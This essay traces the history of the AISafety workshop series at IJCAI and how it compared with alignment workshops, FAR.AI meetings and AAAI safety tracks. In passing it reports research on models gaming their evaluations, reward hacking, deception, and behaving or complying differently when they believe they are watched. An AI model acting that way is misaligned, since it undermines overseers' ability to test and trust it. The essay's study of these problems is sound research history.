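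Work on side effects continued mostly among alignment researchers. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), presented at NeurIPS, extended Turner's method beyond small grid worlds. It also noted that relative reachability is hard to scale because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs to check. Krakovna's next method, in *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, appeared at the same conference. David Lindner, who had co-written a paper on corrupted rewards for AISafety in 2019, took up side effects at SafeAI. His 2021 paper with Matoba and Meulemans, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, cited both Krakovna's and Turner's work.

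A few people moved between the communities. Francis Rhys Ward had worked in York's assurance programme before starting a doctorate on AI and human values at Imperial College London. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Ward still described two separate fields and urged each to learn from the other. Two years later, Ward was the lead author of AISafety's last alignment paper, which was about deception.

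### Later meetings, with little sign of AISafety

The two communities have since come to share the safety case. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted this familiar engineering document to frontier AI, the systems that worry alignment researchers most. They described four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; controls would prevent one; the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended; or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

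McDermid, Jia and Habli responded as engineers. They were most doubtful about the AI adviser. Two models trained on the same data could share a blind spot, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The risk would be worse if the model had learned to game its evaluation. They also questioned a Google DeepMind proposal for a safety case that would keep incidents below a set number, since for a catastrophe any number above zero is too many. They proposed counting how often a safeguard is triggered instead. A target for triggers makes sense if several independent safeguards all have to fail before anyone is harmed.

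McDermid, Jia and Habli called work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety, and work on a system in its setting "downstream" safety. They suggested connecting the two by taking a general problem from alignment research and asking how it would show up in one application. "Distributional shift", for example, means that a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the engineer would ask which road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether the car can detect them from as far away. They presented this as a research programme that would need both communities, much as McDermid and Jia had in 2020.

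The clearest link to the workshop is the three authors' invited paper there in 2019, but they attributed the new interest in AI safety to ChatGPT and the rapid progress that followed.

Another project linked formal verification to catastrophic risk. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. For the robot, developers would have to model the room, define unacceptable damage and prove that the robot's plan stays within the limits. But defining unacceptable damage means writing down everything the robot must not break, which Krakovna and colleagues had set out to avoid.

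Here too the links are between individuals, through the sister workshop, SafeAI. Skalse co-wrote a SafeAI paper in 2021 on the safety properties of a form of logic-based machine learning, and Stuart Russell, another author of the 2024 proposal, reviewed for SafeAI that year. No document found so far credits AISafety with either Guaranteed Safe AI or the use of safety cases for frontier models.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

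The organisers' first call described the foundations of traditional safety engineering as inadequate for machine learning. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a milder view in *The Safety of Autonomy*, arguing that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers must add new methods for perception and decision-making. On that view, AI safety extends an old discipline. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lends this some support. It found a large body of research on practical problems in current systems, much of it continuous with established safety work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warned that tying the field to existential risk could put off researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI poses such a risk.

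In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They object both to treating it as a branch of safety engineering and to defining it by catastrophic risks from future systems. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation would belong as fully as work on loss of control. By that definition, most of AISafety's unclassified majority was doing AI safety. But the definition is so broad that two researchers could both meet it and still have no useful ideas to exchange.

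Car makers already have a standard, under the heading "safety of the intended function", for harm caused by a system that works exactly as built. This puts out of date a common objection to the engineering view, that engineers look for broken parts whereas a misaligned system may do harm without any. An objection that is harder to answer is that engineers rely on tests to predict behaviour in use, and a capable model, unlike a brake valve, might behave well because it is being tested.

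McDermid, Jia and Habli see upstream safety as contributing to downstream safety while remaining a field in its own right, and they propose dividing the work between regulators accordingly. A maritime authority would assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, and a national AI regulator would handle risks that cut across industries, such as the same failure hitting the booking systems for every form of transport at once.

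## How did it compare with alignment workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, and did it make AI safety more acceptable?

AISafety was much smaller than the leading safety workshops at machine-learning conferences, and closer to safety engineering. It probably did little to make AI safety acceptable to mainstream AI researchers. Safety research had reached major conferences before the series began, and it spread fastest in the years when AISafety's proceedings contained no alignment papers.

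Most machine-learning researchers and the leading AI companies publish at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These two conferences and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 12,249 papers in 2025, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the web forum LessWrong. Of the safety papers it counted from 2019 to 2026, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. A safety workshop at these conferences can therefore reach the people who build frontier AI. AISafety had DeepMind authors in 2019 but never had an organiser from one of these companies.

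### Workshops inside the conferences

NeurIPS hosted an alignment workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, on 9 December 2017, 20 months before AISafety first met. Its organisers were Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. One of its three themes was "engineering reliable AI systems", by which the organisers meant machine-learning methods, such as training a model on inputs designed to fool it. They didn't mention hazard analysis or safety cases. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan were already established in alignment research when they later co-wrote papers for AISafety.

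The Machine Learning Safety workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their research related to existential risk, according to its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss such risks explicitly. AISafety had invited papers on AGI since 2019, with two existential-risk institutes on its committee, but the organisers may still have been right, because IJCAI covers all of AI and not just machine learning. The prizes suggest that in 2022 many researchers still needed an incentive to write about existential risk in a conference paper.

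One of the best-paper awards at a NeurIPS workshop went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, all members of a control and verification group, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They studied how to penalise an agent's side effects while still letting it finish its task, a problem that Krakovna and colleagues had brought to AISafety in 2019. AISafety's organisers had wanted this kind of overlap between verification and alignment.

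In 2024, ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* workshop, held in Vienna nine days before the last AISafety, listed 76 papers to AISafety's eight. According to the workshop's site, the organisers concentrated on AI systems already in use and on techniques such as content moderation. Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, who had each co-written an alignment paper for AISafety, co-wrote one of the ICML papers. Dragan was an author of two others, and Ezio Bartocci and Georg Weissenbacher, who work on formal verification, contributed to another. Some former AISafety authors therefore took work to ICML, but these few cases do not establish a general move.

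Some later workshops came closer to engineering. A 2025 NeurIPS workshop on "embodied and safe-assured robotic systems" dealt with self-driving vehicles, robotic arms and humanoid robots in safety-critical settings. The organisers of a 2026 ICML workshop on failures in AI agents asked for things that would mostly be familiar to an accident investigator: an exact definition of each failure, the smallest input that reproduces it, a record of the steps leading up to it, and a repair that others can check.

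Among these NeurIPS and ICML workshops, the largest recorded audience was for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. According to ICML, more than 600 people attended that workshop at NeurIPS in 2025. Its organisers say that poor understanding of neural networks causes problems for safety, but some people may have attended only out of scientific curiosity, so not all 600 should be counted as safety researchers.

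Unlike many of these workshops, AISafety published a permanent volume of proceedings. The SafeGenAI Workshop's *Call for Papers*, for a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, said the workshop would not archive accepted papers, so authors could submit the same work to a conference later. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* set out the same policy. Engineers may value an archived paper they can cite, but AISafety's proceedings had little appeal for alignment researchers who hoped to publish the same work at a main conference.

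### Alignment workshops beside the conferences

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, runs a separate series called the Alignment Workshop. Some editions take place just before NeurIPS or ICML in the same city, but they are not part of the official programme. They are therefore good evidence of demand for alignment meetings, but they don't show whether a conference would select one.

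The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) had 129 participants and met just before ICML that July. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic sat on the programme committee of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, held immediately before NeurIPS in December 2025. Krakovna, an AISafety author in 2019, helped plan the *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026, which was not attached to either conference.

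FAR.AI also brought formal verification and alignment together more directly than AISafety had. Its April 2024 workshop in Berkeley, for scientists interested in quantitative safety guarantees, led to the position paper on Guaranteed Safe AI. According to FAR.AI's *Specialized Workshops*, the scientists had "independently converged" on similar approaches beforehand. The idea is therefore unlikely to have begun at AISafety.

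The clearest sign of interest in engineering came at the Seoul Alignment Workshop on 6 July 2026, just before ICML. Nearly 200 people attended, and FAR.AI's own account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes researchers trying to make AI safety more like an engineering discipline. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. He proposed measuring AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. On his measures, accuracy had risen steadily over recent generations of models while reliability had barely changed.

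Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wanted a technical standard that would give better than 99% confidence that a system is safe. Tests alone cannot supply that confidence when failures must be very rare. Suppose "safe" means fewer than one serious failure in 10 million hours, and failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

To be 99% confident that the true failure rate is below λ, testers must run the system without a failure for t = ln(100)/λ, or about 46 million hours. A system with failure rate λ would have only a 1% chance of running that long without failing. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than five years, and after any change to the model, testers would have to decide whether to start again.

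Safety engineers have long faced this problem, which is one reason they combine test results with arguments about a system's design. Gleave similarly proposed building systems from parts that people can test separately, then using what is known about the parts to argue that the whole system is safe. But this works only if the parts do not share a weakness. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand, together they would miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but still one in a thousand if they fail against the same attacks. FAR.AI's testers often find that an attack defeats every safeguard on a commercial model except one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system.

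Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented evidence in Seoul that models also behave differently under observation. They complied with instructions more often as the stated chance of being watched increased.

Few certification engineers seem to have attended. The speakers FAR.AI names came from universities, AI companies, government institutes and safety organisations, and none came from an aircraft, rail or car manufacturer. Two years earlier, AISafety had a keynote on certifying machine learning for aviation and no alignment papers. FAR.AI names a Cynthia Chen as moderator of the opening panel. She may be the Xin Cynthia Chen who served on all six AISafety committees, but FAR.AI gives no affiliation that would confirm this.

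None of these meetings published what share of its participants were safety engineers, so the last column below describes the visible engineering content instead. A dash means the organisers' announcements and programmes did not give that detail.

| Meeting | Organisers | Funding or prizes | Size | Archived proceedings | Topics | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety, IJCAI 2019–2024 | Engineers, AI academics and existential-risk institutes | CSER sponsored 2019; sum unknown | 8 to 20 papers a year | Yes; later optional | Robustness, assurance, some alignment | Strong throughout |
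| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NeurIPS 2017 | Five academics | — | — | — | Learning human preferences, reliability | Machine-learning methods only |
| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | — | $100,000 in prizes | — | — | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, existential risk | Little in the announcement |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML 2024 | Nine researchers | — | 76 papers | — | Safeguards for deployed models | Little in the announcement |
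| Safe-Assured Robotic Systems, NeurIPS 2025 | Nine researchers | — | — | — | Safe robots and vehicles | Strong |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | Two listed organisers | — | Over 600 people at the 2025 edition | No | How neural networks work | None apparent |
| Seoul Alignment Workshop, beside ICML 2026 | FAR.AI | — | Nearly 200 people | —; some recorded talks | Reliability, deception, evaluation, governance | A frequent subject, with few engineers |

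### Had AI safety already become acceptable?

The best argument for AISafety's importance is that the main conferences accepted very little safety research when it began. The LessWrong analysis found nine AI safety papers among the 2,701 accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019. AISafety had eight alignment papers that year. The two counts use different rules, and workshops have a much lower bar for acceptance, but AISafety was one of the few places at a large AI conference where alignment researchers could present several papers together.

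The series also had peer review, reviewers from industry, and a place at IJCAI six times. These are some evidence that the workshop made AI safety more acceptable, but weaker evidence than they might appear. Reviewers from Thales or BMW already accepted safety as a proper subject for research. The sceptics were more likely to be machine-learning researchers, and light reviewing by a sympathetic committee would not have persuaded many of them. Repeated selection shows that IJCAI considered the topic suitable for a workshop, but it is hard to know how much competition AISafety faced. For 2026, ICML chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*), and NeurIPS chose 102 from 477 (NeurIPS, 2026). There is no comparable figure for IJCAI.

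In slides from February 2020, Espinoza and colleagues wrote that AI safety had "been recently recognized as a legitimate domain", but did not say by whom. The AISafety workshop had been held only once by then, so if they were right, most of that recognition must have come from elsewhere.

The *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, in February 2017, followed editions at the AAAI conferences of 2015 and 2016. Its programme included a talk on "AI rebellion". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016. It presented accidents in machine learning as five practical research problems, including side effects and reward hacking. It was a report, so it doesn't show that conference reviewers accepted the subject, but it gave machine-learning researchers problems they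 could study without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. Steinhardt, a co-author, helped to organise the NeurIPS workshop the next year.

The big increase came later. Safety papers made up 1.0% of those accepted at the three conferences in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Large language models are the most likely explanation. They gave alignment researchers widely used systems to experiment on and everyone else a practical reason to care whether a model follows instructions. Interpretability and alignment training are the two most common subjects among the safety papers.

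A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the percentages are approximate. They also leave out much of the work of AISafety's engineers, because the analysis puts reliability in a separate category. But the rise is too large to be explained by how papers were labelled, and it reached well beyond the existing safety community. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the analysis tracked, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the new authors were apparently mainstream researchers who had taken up the subject. This is good evidence that AI safety became more acceptable, but weak evidence that a small workshop at another conference was responsible.

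### Who opened the main programmes to safety?

The best case for some influence comes from AAAI, which hosted the sister workshop SafeAI. AAAI added a special track for safety papers to the main program of its February 2023 conference. *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* covered formal methods, checking systems while they run, and safe interaction between people and machines, all of which would have suited SafeAI well.

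The timing is also consistent with the workshops having influenced the track. AAAI collects papers in the summer before each conference, so it must have planned the track before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then SafeAI had met at AAAI four times, and a steady supply of submissions could have shown the conference that there was enough interest. But AAAI's call does not mention SafeAI, and none of the AISafety organisers chaired the new track. Its chairs were Chuchu Fan of MIT, Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon. Any influence would have come more from SafeAI than from AISafety.

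For 2024, AAAI widened the track to "safe, robust and responsible" AI, citing the surge of interest in generative models. For 2025, it announced a track on AI alignment, just after alignment papers had disappeared from AISafety. The new track's stated goal was to put alignment "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Its topics included superintelligence and scalable oversight, but the list of keywords no longer included formal methods.

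The people who ran these tracks had closer ties to the machine-learning workshops than to AISafety. Tatsunori Hashimoto co-chaired the 2024 track and helped to organise the ICML safety workshop that summer. Hadfield-Menell, an organiser of the 2017 NeurIPS workshop, has co-chaired the alignment track for all three conferences from 2025 to 2027. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote an AISafety paper in 2019, but this is weak evidence for crediting AISafety, since the NeurIPS workshop came first. The latest call, from AAAI (2026), adds "auditing and assurance" to the keywords and covers what happens to measurement when systems recognise that they are being tested. Safety engineers would have much to contribute on auditing and assurance.

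A conference can accept safety research without listing it as a topic. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists "socio-technical aspects of AI" but no topic named safety or alignment, although the share of safety papers at NeurIPS has been similar to the shares at ICML and ICLR. This comparison lacks the dates when ICLR and IJCAI first named safety in their main calls, so AAAI is the only conference here with a clear starting date.

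### Safety at IJCAI without AISafety

IJCAI continued to host safety workshops after the series ended. For 2026, IJCAI listed five with an obvious connection:

- SAFER, on a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents (one day)
- RobustifAI, on reliable generative AI (one day)
- AIGC Safety, on AI-generated content and the models that produce it (half a day)
- TRUST-AI, a European workshop on trustworthy AI (two days)
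- Safe Physical AI (two days)

These meetings had six and a half days in total, compared with one day for AISafety in 2024. IJCAI participants evidently still wanted to discuss safety, but most of the meetings focused on particular technologies, and none had a title that mentioned bringing engineers and alignment researchers together. SAFER's roadmap resembles the AI Safety Landscape but covers only agents.

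IJCAI's list does not include the organisers' names, so some people from AISafety may have been involved. None of the titles describes its workshop as a continuation of AISafety, and Safe Physical AI was billed as the first of its kind at IJCAI.
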